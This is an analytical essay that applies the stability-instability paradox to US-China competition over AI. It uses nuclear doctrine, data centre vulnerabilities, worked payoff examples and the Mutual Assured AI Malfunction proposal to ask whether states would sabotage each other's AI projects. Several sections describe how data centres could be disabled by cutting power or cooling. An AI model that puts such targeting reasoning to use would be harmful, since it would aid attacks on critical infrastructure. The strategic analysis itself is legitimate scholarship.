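# The stability-instability paradox and sabotage between nuclear-armed AI rivals

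## The paradox and the question about AI rivals

The stability-instability paradox is a theory in international relations about how nuclear weapons affect conflict short of nuclear war. When two states can each destroy the other, neither can expect to gain from an all-out war, so the relationship is stable in the sense that such a war becomes less likely. But if each government trusts the other to stop well short of mutual destruction, a border clash, a proxy war or an act of sabotage looks less dangerous, and governments may turn to these more readily, which creates instability at lower levels of conflict. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the idea in his 1965 essay *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. The usual example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war with each other but took opposing sides in wars in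 Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and are competing to build the most capable AI systems. Training and running those systems requires AI infrastructure, meaning data centres, chips, power supply and software. A government that feared its rival's progress might attempt sub-nuclear sabotage, which means damaging some of this infrastructure by cyber, covert or limited military means while keeping the damage below the level that could bring a nuclear reply. Some strategists expect the threat of such sabotage to deter states from any bid for AI dominance, a proposed condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If the paradox is right, the nuclear weapons on both sides should make sabotage more attractive, because they make the threat of nuclear retaliation hard to believe.

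### The nuclear terms

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine on patrol is the standard example, since an attacker cannot easily find and destroy it. *Mutual vulnerability* means that each of two states has a second-strike capability against the other, as the United States and Russia do.

Owning the weapons is not enough to create that condition. In the early 1950s American bombers stood on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed most of them. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence "is not automatic" and would be harder to achieve in the following decade than most people supposed. The paradox assumes that the top level is stable. If one side's weapons might not survive a first strike, that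 side has reason to fear any attack that looks like the beginning of one, and a small conflict is no longer obviously safe.

The *nuclear threshold* is the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Governments declare very different thresholds. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that China repeated its policy of never using nuclear weapons first in November 2025, in a white paper, and that Russia's doctrine of November 2024 appears to widen the circumstances in which Russia could use them. If China kept to its policy, it would not respond to non-nuclear sabotage with nuclear weapons, however much damage the sabotage did. An attacker would have to decide how far to trust that policy. Kristensen and Korda note that China's new silos and its possible move towards launching missiles on warning of an attack have already started a debate about the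 pledge.

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a state escalates if it answers a cyberattack on a data centre with missiles. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, before any threat is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to have one. An attack on a rival's unfinished AI project would be preventive in the same way.

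### The rivals and the distance between them

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Only a few of them have serious developers of advanced AI, and the two that matter most are the United States and China.

Their arsenals are far from equal. In January 2026, by Kristensen and Korda's estimates, the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, which includes all usable warheads, on missiles or in storage. It had 5,042 counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. China had about 620, some 20 more than a year before. Russia had the largest stockpile, about 4,400, or 5,420 with retired warheads. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the present US or Russian stockpile, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's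 press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

The paradox, though, depends less on the totals than on what would survive a first strike. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps 34 were with operational forces in January, an estimate they call very uncertain. But the US Department of Defense believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and now keeps missile submarines on almost continuous patrol. Kristensen and Korda read the deployment of warheads, together with an early-warning system that China is developing, as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. Mutual vulnerability between the United States and China therefore depends on a smaller Chinese force than Russia's, but it is probably increasing. If Snyder was right, the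 incentive for conflict at lower levels should be increasing too.

The AI gap is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, in data up to December 2025. Later estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, more recently gave a figure of six and a half months.

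Sources disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the gap between the two countries' best models "has closed almost completely". In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot presented its model Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. That assessment relied partly on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, which is a weaker guide to frontier capability than a broad set of tests. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A gap of six to nine months seems the most defensible estimate.

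That is a short time compared with the years it takes to plan and build a large data centre, so sabotage can look useful in theory. Delaying the leading projects by half a year might change who is ahead. A government would also be acting on its own estimate of the gap, which may be inaccurate. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have put Chinese models behind throughout the past year, yet many people in the United States still believe that China is catching up or winning. Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. If so, fear of a rival's breakthrough could lead a government to launch a preventive attack even when the benchmarks gave it no reason to.

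### Why data centres are exposed

Unlike a nuclear submarine, a large data centre cannot be hidden, because it stands at a known address, draws hundreds of megawatts from the grid and needs a great deal of cooling. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier AI data centres in the United States and China, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. One of them is Project Rainier, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The researchers estimated that it draws 751 megawatts, about three quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and has computing capacity equivalent to about 471,000 high-end processors. They estimated that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, part of an OpenAI programme, draws 295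 megawatts.

An attacker could stop the processors without reaching them, by cutting off their electricity or, for the densest equipment, their liquid cooling. Racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack drawing more than 100 needs liquid cooling. Older data centres cannot take over the work unless their owners rebuild them, so a company that lost a large site could not simply move to any free building. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that a state would target such buildings.

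How much a rival could gain by this is less clear. The Maryland and Sandia model is qualitative, with no numerical simulation, and the researchers call their forecasts notional. It identifies what an attacker might degrade but doesn't estimate how many months of progress the target would lose. Five hyperscalers (companies that run cloud computing on the largest scale) own more than two thirds of the world's computing power, according to an April 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but each has many sites, and the number is rising. Epoch AI expects Stargate alone to pass 9 gigawatts by 2029, and six more US sites were under construction in the spring. A programme of that size would suffer less from losing one building. The loss also wouldn't destroy a finished model, because the developer can keep copies of its files elsewhere.

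The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, 80,000 Hours reports, and Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by renting American chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also uses a cluster in Norway. If the United States struck these data centres, it would be attacking a third country, in Norway's case a NATO ally. It could more easily forbid the rentals, since US companies make the chips. China could not as easily cut off American companies, because it has much less legal or commercial control over the infrastructure they use.

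### Four kinds of act

"Sabotage" can cover very different acts, and the risk of a violent reply depends a good deal on which one a state commits. Espionage belongs in the comparison even though it damages nothing, because the same network intrusion can be used for theft or sabotage, and the victim may not know which it has found.

| Act | How visible it is | How easily the victim can attribute it | Whether it is likely to kill |
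|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage: copying secrets, models or designs | Low; success depends on secrecy | Hard, and often late | No |
| Covert sabotage: hidden damage to equipment, software or supplies | The fault may show, but can pass for an accident | Hard; the attacker means to stay deniable | Unlikely, though accidents can follow |
| Open cyberattack: disruption that the attacker does little to hide | High once services fail | Easy if the attacker claims it, otherwise slower | Unlikely directly; possible if power or hospitals fail too |
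| Limited strike: an open military attack, restricted in targets and scale | Immediate and public | Usually easy | Yes, if anyone is on the site |

These judgements are rough, especially those in the last column, which are based on the nature of each act rather than casualty counts. The judgements on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) have slightly more support. Help Net Security notes that cyber intrusions and supply-chain interference leave less evidence of the attacker than a physical strike does.

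Less evidence can make a covert act safer for the attacker. A government that does not know who damaged its data centre may have no one to retaliate against, and one that privately suspects a rival can keep quiet without looking weak. But less evidence can also lead the victim to blame the wrong state or mistake an accident for an attack, whereas a public strike leaves no doubt about what happened and where it ended.

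The state that is behind can also spy on its rival and copy its models instead of sabotaging them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone. The actual gap is smaller, largely because of distillation from American models. A country that learns so much from its rival's systems would lose something by wrecking them. Sabotage could become more attractive if American companies managed to stop the copying.

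### Two separate questions

One question is whether mutual vulnerability makes sabotage more tempting. Rivals sabotaged one another long before 1945, so finding that nuclear-armed states do it proves little. We would need evidence that these states sabotage one another more than they would have without the weapons.

The other question is whether sabotage would stay limited. That depends on how the victim responds, which depends on whether it identifies the attacker correctly, how much it thinks it has lost, and what it expects to happen next. Leaders could be right that nuclear weapons discourage a large war and still misjudge how a rival will respond to a particular act of sabotage.

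The brief war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows why it helps to keep the two questions separate. SIPRI (2026) counts six interstate armed conflicts that year, up from three in 2024, and this was the only one in which each side had its own nuclear weapons and fought the other directly. According to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. The war is some evidence on the second question, because the fighting stayed limited even though India struck targets about as sensitive as any. It is almost no evidence on the first, since India might have struck sooner or harder if neither country had nuclear weapons.

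The two questions are still connected, because the temptation depends on what leaders expect. A government that thinks sabotage would probably escalate has little reason to feel safer because it has a second-strike capability. The danger arises when leaders are wrongly confident that the conflict would stay limited. No destructive attack by the United States or China on the other's AI projects is publicly known, so nobody can settle either question by studying these two rivals alone. The evidence has to come from other nuclear-armed pairs, attacks on other kinds of target, and experiments in which people play leaders.

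## When a cap on escalation makes sabotage attractive

The paradox grew out of an American problem in Europe in the 1950s. The United States had promised to defend its allies there against a Soviet army that looked much stronger than theirs. According to *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005), NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its own western regions. Later analysts doubted that the Soviet advantage was so large. The United States made up the difference by threatening nuclear retaliation. That threat became harder to believe once the Soviet Union could strike back at American cities, because a president who might fight a nuclear war to save the United States probably wouldn't fight one to save France or Germany.

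The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that, to the extent that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it "increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Michael Krepon, an American analyst of nuclear risk, quotes this line in his essay *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. He also quotes a 1961 book by Snyder, who thought that Soviet leaders could attempt a range of minor ventures "with impunity, despite the objective existence of some probability of retaliation".

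### From a stable balance to small attacks

Snyder's 1965 essay starts with two rivals that are each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. An all-out attack would be suicidal, and so would an all-out reply to a smaller attack. The threat of such a reply is therefore hard to believe, so a government considering a small attack can almost ignore the risk of nuclear war and consider only how its rival would respond by other means. If it expects a weak response, it has less reason to hold back than it would if any clash might set off a rush to strike first.

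The American political scientist Robert Jervis later wrote that when neither side has reason to start an all-out nuclear war, the balance between them "will become less stable at lower levels of violence". Krepon quotes this from Jervis's 1984 book, *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, and Kapur cites his 1989 book, *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, for the same claim. Snyder and Jervis were thinking mainly of armies, but the argument also applies to conflict below conventional war. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, counts everything at the "conventional level or below" as sub-nuclear conflict, which would include sabotage.

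The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used the argument. Kapur notes that between 1958 and 1962 he threatened action against Berlin on the ground that the United States would not start a nuclear war over it. The episode is good evidence that leaders understood the argument, but Khrushchev never seized West Berlin, so it is weaker evidence that they trusted it.

Snyder himself gave a reason to doubt the paradox. If neither side can gain from a surprise first strike, a nuclear war is more likely to grow in steps from a small conflict than to begin all at once. Fear of this gradual escalation could deter small provocations as well as large ones, so a stable nuclear balance could make lower levels of conflict more stable too.

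Jervis leaned in this direction for most of his career, although he is often associated with the paradox. In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), he largely defended the policy of assured destruction, under which the United States needed only a reliable ability to destroy Soviet cities after absorbing a first strike. Advocates of "flexible response" wanted limited nuclear options for many kinds of attack because they thought the threat to destroy cities wasn't credible. Supporters of assured destruction answered that the danger of total destruction influences leaders at every stage, from the first threat to the use of force.

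In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis attributed the paradox to some observers who believed that the Soviet Union was using the nuclear stalemate as a shield behind which it could send aid, surrogate troops and even its own forces into Africa. He replied that a state can't safely use a local military advantage where the defender's interests are deeply involved, because the fighting might escalate even if neither side wanted it to. Under this argument, the paradox could still hold where the defender cares less, as the United States presumably did about much of Africa.

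To make a Soviet attack in Europe less attractive, Kapur explains, the United States deliberately made it more likely that such an attack would end in nuclear war. It stationed ground troops there partly as a trip wire, so that any invasion would involve American forces from the start, and it added short-range nuclear weapons that an invasion would probably draw into the fighting. These measures weakened the cap on escalation. A government could try something similar with its AI infrastructure, for example by placing military computing in the same buildings, but this would raise the risk of war over an accident or a misattributed fault.

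### A firm cap or a shared risk

Scholars who agree that the paradox causes small wars disagree about how. Kapur found two incompatible explanations in the literature on South Asia. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, who disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, both argued that leaders fight small wars because they believe a limited war will stay limited. Šumit Ganguly and Lowell Dittmer attributed small wars to the fear of escalation. Kapur argues that only the first explanation fits the paradox as Cold War strategists understood it, but he attributes Pakistan's attacks on India to the danger of escalation.

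If the cap is firm, nuclear weapons no longer affect the contest, and the state with the advantage at lower levels of conflict benefits. In Cold War Europe, that was the Soviet Union. In a contest of sabotage, it would be the state with better access to its rival's systems or fewer valuable sites to lose. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) demonstrates this logic with a simple model of rational leaders and concludes that conventional conflict becomes more likely as the nuclear balance becomes more stable. The model alone does not establish whether the historical data fit this pattern.

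The American economist Thomas Schelling did not believe that escalation had a firm cap. He saw competition between nuclear-armed states as "The Manipulation of Risk", the title of a chapter in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Neither side can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but either can take a step that makes an accidental one slightly more likely, and leave the rival to decide whether to give way or let the danger grow. This is brinkmanship, or pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of nuclear war that neither side fully controls. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) opens with a passage in which Schelling wrote that a main consequence of limited war, and potentially a main purpose, "is to raise the risk of larger war".

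Since by assumption nobody wants the war, the risk of one must have some other source, and Schram lists several. A warning system could malfunction during a conflict, when officers are more likely to believe a false alarm. A soldier could misread a map, or a commander could exceed his orders. An attack on communications could also inadvertently threaten a government's second-strike capability by damaging the systems it uses to control its nuclear forces. This last source matters most for cyber sabotage, because an intruder may not know what else depends on the network it disables.

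If every clash carries some risk of escalation, the state willing to accept more risk should win the contest, even if its forces are weaker. An attacker can then do a small amount of damage in the hope that the victim will find a firm reply too dangerous. This could also produce sabotage between nuclear-armed rivals, but the attacker would act because it expects the victim to be more afraid of escalation than it is, rather than because a firm cap has removed its own fear.

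The two accounts also imply opposite remedies. Suppose both governments built more secure nuclear forces and a reliable hotline. If the firm-cap account is correct, these measures would make nuclear war less likely but sabotage more tempting. If attackers are instead exploiting the fear of escalation, the measures should make sabotage less attractive, because the victim would be less afraid to respond.

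Schelling's account gives the balance of military power almost no role, which is odd, because a state that uses more force usually gets more of what it wants. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds military power to the theory. In Powell's model, the challenger decides how much power to bring to a dispute. More power improves its chance of prevailing locally but also increases the risk that the conflict becomes nuclear. One of the main results is that the challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. For Powell, the nuclear balance is less stable when each addition of force creates more nuclear risk.

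Sabotage fits this model fairly well. A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI project, but thought the rival cared more about the project than it did, would prefer a hidden fault to a missile, even though the missile would do more damage. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes the same dilemma for governments that threaten a nuclear-armed rival during a crisis. It argues that such a threat works only if the challenger has a limited conventional option that can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger has set for itself. That theory is about coercion, though, and covert sabotage is poorly suited to coercion because a government can't extract a concession with damage it refuses to admit causing.

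Schram disputes the idea that more force always means more risk. In Powell's model it does, and so challengers generally behave with restraint. Schram argues that nuclear risk depends largely on how long a conflict lasts, and that a one-sided conflict ends sooner. In his model the chance that a conflict ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional fight, n is the rate at which fighting produces a nuclear exchange, and α sets how quickly fighting ends by conventional means. Take invented values of 0.01 for n and 0.05 for α. If the two sides are evenly matched, so that p is 0.5, the chance of a nuclear exchange is about 4.8%. If the defender is strong enough to win nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1.8%, because the expected length of the conflict falls from 4.8 units of time to 1.8.

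Nuclear risk can therefore make leaders more aggressive, since a heavy blow may end a conflict before it turns nuclear. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly, which would be puzzling if nuclear risk always produced restraint. The same reasoning implies that one disabling act of sabotage might be safer than months of small disruptions. But Schram leaves for later research the case where a heavier first strike is itself more likely to provoke a nuclear response. A large, sudden attack on a country's leading AI sites could easily be such a case, especially if the victim took it for the start of a wider war.

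### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the relations between them matter. A government is considering covert sabotage of a rival's AI project. The sabotage has a 0.5 chance of success, and success is worth 40. There is also a 0.5 chance that the rival retaliates in kind, for a loss of 10. The expected gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20 and the expected loss from retaliation is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the sabotage has a net expected value of 15, not counting the chance of war.

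Suppose first that neither state has nuclear weapons, and that the attacker would lose 300 in a war between them. The government should hold back if the chance of war exceeds 15/300, or 5%. If both states have nuclear weapons, and any war would be nuclear and make the attacker lose 10,000, the threshold falls to 15/10,000, or 0.15%.

Nuclear weapons have made war about 33 times as damaging, so they make sabotage more attractive only if they also cut the chance of escalation by a factor of more than 33. For example, suppose that without nuclear weapons, sabotage had a 10% chance of leading to war. The expected loss from war was then 30, which was more than the government would gain from sabotage. If nuclear weapons reduce that chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 10 and sabotage has a net benefit of 5. If they reduce it only to 1%, the expected loss rises to 100, so the government has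 much more reason to hold back than before, even though war is ten times less likely.

So the paradox holds only if nuclear weapons make escalation so unlikely that the smaller chance outweighs the greater damage, which takes more than making leaders cautious. Snyder's two arguments differ on how unlikely escalation becomes. If the cap is firm, the chance of nuclear war is close to zero and the damage it would do hardly matters. But if every clash carries some risk of nuclear war, even a small risk may be enough to deter.

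Real rivals could also fight a conventional war that never becomes nuclear, so a more realistic calculation includes both dangers. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the chance of a conventional war would be 6%, with an expected loss of 18. Sabotage then loses 3 overall. With nuclear weapons, the chance of a conventional war falls to 2%, with an expected loss of 6, and there is a 0.05% chance of a nuclear war, with an expected loss of 5. Sabotage now gains 4 overall. But if the chance of nuclear war is 0.1%, sabotage loses 1.

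A difference of one in two thousand has changed the decision. No intelligence agency can estimate the risk of nuclear war that precisely. Jervis calls the possibility of quick and deadly escalation significant but "impossible to quantify". In practice, leaders would have to decide whether to treat a very small risk as zero, and the paradox is strongest among leaders who treat it that way.

### When both sides value the project

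Governments might value an AI project much more than this. If success is worth 400 instead of 40, the expected gain from sabotage is 200, or 195 after the cost of retaliation. The government can then tolerate a much greater risk of war.

| Value of success | Net gain before escalation | Highest tolerable chance of a conventional war costing 300 | Highest tolerable chance of a nuclear war costing 10,000 |
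|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 5% | 0.15% |
| 400 | 195 | 65% | 1.95% |

Here, delaying a computing project is just worth a nearly 2% chance of nuclear war, which is an extraordinary risk. An AI race could therefore make sabotage more tempting even if the nuclear balance stayed the same, mainly because the stakes would be higher and not because of the stability-instability paradox.

But the calculation has changed only the attacker's values. If the attacker thinks stopping the project is worth 400, the target probably values the project about as highly, since both are responding to the same expected advantage. The target would then retaliate more often and more severely, and would be more willing to take a step that might lead to war. Suppose it is certain to retaliate, inflicting a loss of 150 on the attacker. The net gain before escalation falls from 195 to 50, and the tolerable chance of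 nuclear war falls from 1.95% to 0.5%. If the target's anger has also raised the actual chance to 1%, the attacker loses 50 overall. Higher stakes therefore increase both the attacker's willingness to take risks and the risk itself, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the willingness rises faster.

In Schram's model, a defender can deter a challenge only if it is willing to fight back and fighting would be bad enough for the challenger. Nuclear risk makes fighting worse for both sides, so it discourages the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. When neither side values the disputed asset much, deterrence usually depends on the defender's willingness, so extra nuclear risk makes a challenge harder to deter. Extra risk makes a challenge easier to deter when both sides value the asset highly, because deterrence then usually depends on how bad fighting would be for the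 challenger.

For AI, this suggests that fear of escalation would protect minor facilities least. A government might not risk a wider conflict over a damaged substation or a delayed shipment of chips, and its rival could count on that. The government would be more likely to take the risk over a project that it believed would determine its place in the world. The parallel is loose, because Schram's disputes concern assets that one state could seize, whereas a saboteur only destroys or delays. Still, the paradox seems more plausible for repeated small acts of sabotage than for one attempt to cripple a leading programme.

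Leaders may also misjudge the risk most badly when they care most. Jervis cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke's finding that states which challenged deterrence had almost always believed they could calculate and control the risks. He adds that people who find a situation intolerable are under psychological pressure to conclude that they can change it. A government desperate to stop a rival's AI project might therefore persuade itself that the chance of escalation was 0.1% when a calmer observer would have said 2%.

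### When survival is at stake

All of this assumes that the prize is worth less than survival. Schram says his model covers disputes in which neither side would deliberately launch a nuclear strike to keep the asset. Snyder's argument depends on the same assumption. A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe because the victim would be sacrificing its cities for something less important. If losing that thing looked as bad as losing the cities, the threat would no longer be absurd.

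Some people expect advanced AI to raise the stakes that far. They think AGI, meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead great enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race would gain so much. But governments would act on what they believed, and a government that expected domination could value stopping its rival almost as much as avoiding nuclear war. Replacing 400 with 10,000 in the worked example raises the tolerable chance of nuclear war to almost 50%, so the risk of escalation would do little to deter sabotage.

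An AI lead could also destroy the mutual vulnerability that the paradox depends on. If AI let the leading state reliably find its rival's missile submarines, or intercept most of the missiles launched in reply, the rival would lose its second-strike capability and the leading state could attack without expecting ruin. Jervis argues that nuclear weapons contribute to peace because an all-out war that devastates both sides "cannot be seen as a path to security", and that reason for peace would disappear if one side could avoid the devastation.

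The danger of sabotage would begin before the technology worked. Schram notes that a state about to lose its second-strike capability might take dramatic steps to preserve it, including attacking the forces that threatened it. Sabotaging an AI project might be the mildest of these steps. A state that did this would be acting out of fear that the nuclear balance was about to become unstable, whereas the stability-instability paradox describes states that attack because they already feel safe. Either motive could lead a state to disable a data centre, but the two call for opposite responses. A government that wanted to calm a frightened rival would try to show that the rival's nuclear forces were safe. The same reassurance would do no good if the rival already felt safe, and it might encourage more attacks.

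The paradox therefore applies best to a middle range of stakes. The AI project must matter enough to be worth sabotaging, but not so much that the victim would risk nuclear war to defend it or that the attacker fears for its own survival. A lead of a few months in commercial models falls within that range, while a project that both governments expected to neutralise the weaker side's nuclear forces would exceed it. A government may not know which kind of project its rival is building, since the same data centre could serve either.

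### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

The paradox explains why sabotage might look safe, but a government also needs a reason to attempt it. If both sides would lose from a contest of sabotage, they should prefer a deal in which the leading state keeps most of the benefits of its AI systems and promises not to use them against its rival. However, a rising state faces a commitment problem. It can't credibly promise restraint, because it will be stronger once its project succeeds and nobody will be able to hold it to the promise.

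Another example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to an attack that both sides regret. Two equally powerful states share benefits worth 100, and each has 50. One is building an AI system that will let it take 80 and leave its rival with 20. The rival can prevent this by sabotage, which keeps the shares equal, but the damage and retaliation take 20 from each side and leave each with 30. The builder would much rather promise its rival 35 and keep 65, and the rival would accept, since 35 is better than 30. But once the system works, the builder can take 80 whatever it promised. The rival foresees this and attacks now, because 30 is better than 20.

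The rival in this example attacks because its position is about to get worse. Neither state is irrational or misinformed, and neither wants conflict for its own sake. Jervis argues more generally that starting a war one doesn't expect to win can be rational if the consequences of not fighting look worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply similar reasoning to AI. In their view, governments that believe AGI would bring a decisive advantage have an incentive to wage preventive war, especially against an adversary that "will not, or cannot" credibly commit to not using AGI to dominate them.

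A promise to slow down faces a problem even earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the reasoning of people who favour a race. If both states hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can trust a bare promise to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model because they think a race would be dangerous even for the winner. A state that agreed with them would have its own reasons to keep the promise, but it would still have to convince its rival that it agreed.

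The commitment problem doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. Israel had the same kind of motive for bombing Osirak, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon to reply with. Nuclear weapons change how a government acts on that motive. A government that feared a nuclear-armed rival's rise would find open war unacceptable, which would make sabotage look like the tolerable alternative. An observer of such an attack could not easily tell whether the attacker acted because escalation was capped, or would have acted anyway and kept the attack small because of the nuclear danger.

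Sabotage is also a poor solution to the problem that motivates it, because it delays the rival's project without making the rival's promises more believable. The saboteur faces the same choice once the damaged site is working again. In the example, one attack reduces the saboteur's payoff by 20, to 30. A second attack would reduce it by another 20, to 10, which is less than the 20 it would have had by doing nothing. Each further attack would also bring another risk of the accidents on Schram's list. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction tries to avoid repeated attacks by using the *threat* of sabotage to restrain the rival, in place of a believable promise.

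## What strategists have argued about sabotage between AI rivals

Dan Hendrycks, founder and director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans on nearly all tasks, rival great powers would sabotage the project rather than wait to be dominated. Since every government can foresee this, they argue, each has a reason not to try to build it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that they expected this to become "the default regime".

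### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay defending the paper against its critics, that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even find a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. No promise of restraint would reassure its rivals. An "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next, could quickly turn a lead of a few months into one too large to close. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could prevent this, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

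Sabotage would come in steps, which the paper calls an escalation ladder. A government would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. It would strike data centres with missiles or bombs only if everything milder had failed. Each step would warn the builder about the next. If two governments had failed to agree on what was unacceptable, a small early attack could still show what the attacker would not accept.

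"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to keep sabotage limited. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular developments. They would build data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill few people. Chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections would let rivals see enough of each other's projects to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service. Governments would also avoid protecting an AI project so heavily that a rival took the protection as preparation to pull ahead.

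The last measure would deliberately leave a government's most valuable technology open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences and so remained vulnerable to each other's missiles. But Hendrycks and Khoja are wary of taking the nuclear comparison too far. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack a project before it is finished. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

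*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Most governments would probably agree with the RAND commentary today. Training an AI system is normal and legitimate, while *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, describes firing missiles at a data centre as "beyond the pale". Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but an attacker would face the norms in force at the time. A government that saw its own project as ordinary research would treat an attack on it as aggression.

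### Safe enough to threaten, dangerous enough to deter

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on two conditions that are in tension. The state threatening sabotage must believe it could carry it out without starting a ruinous war, or it is bluffing. The state building the project must believe it would lose more by continuing than by stopping. But if sabotage is very safe for both sides, the builder may as well continue and see what happens.

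Rehman and colleagues objected that halting a project has "essentially the same costs" as losing it to an attack. Stopping guarantees a loss that the builder might avoid by continuing, since the attack may never come or may fail.

An extension of the earlier worked example shows when the threat could succeed. Again, the numbers are invented. The builder gains V from finishing the project, and its rival gains the same amount from stopping it. If the builder continues, the rival attacks. The attack stops the project with probability q and leads to a nuclear war with probability r, and a nuclear war costs each side W. The rival is willing to attack if

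qV > rW

and the builder prefers to stop if

(1 − q)V < rW

Both conditions must hold for the threat to deter. With V at 400 and W at 10,000, they give these limits:

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | The rival will attack if the chance of war is below | The builder will stop if the chance of war is above | Can the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6% | 0.4% | Yes, between the two |
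| 80% | 3.2% | 0.8% | Yes, between the two |
| 60% | 2.4% | 1.6% | Yes, but barely |
| 40% | 1.6% | 2.4% | No |

In this model, the threat can work only if sabotage succeeds more than half the time. The danger of war that would make the builder stop also discourages the rival from attacking, so the rival must have more to gain from attacking than the builder has from continuing.

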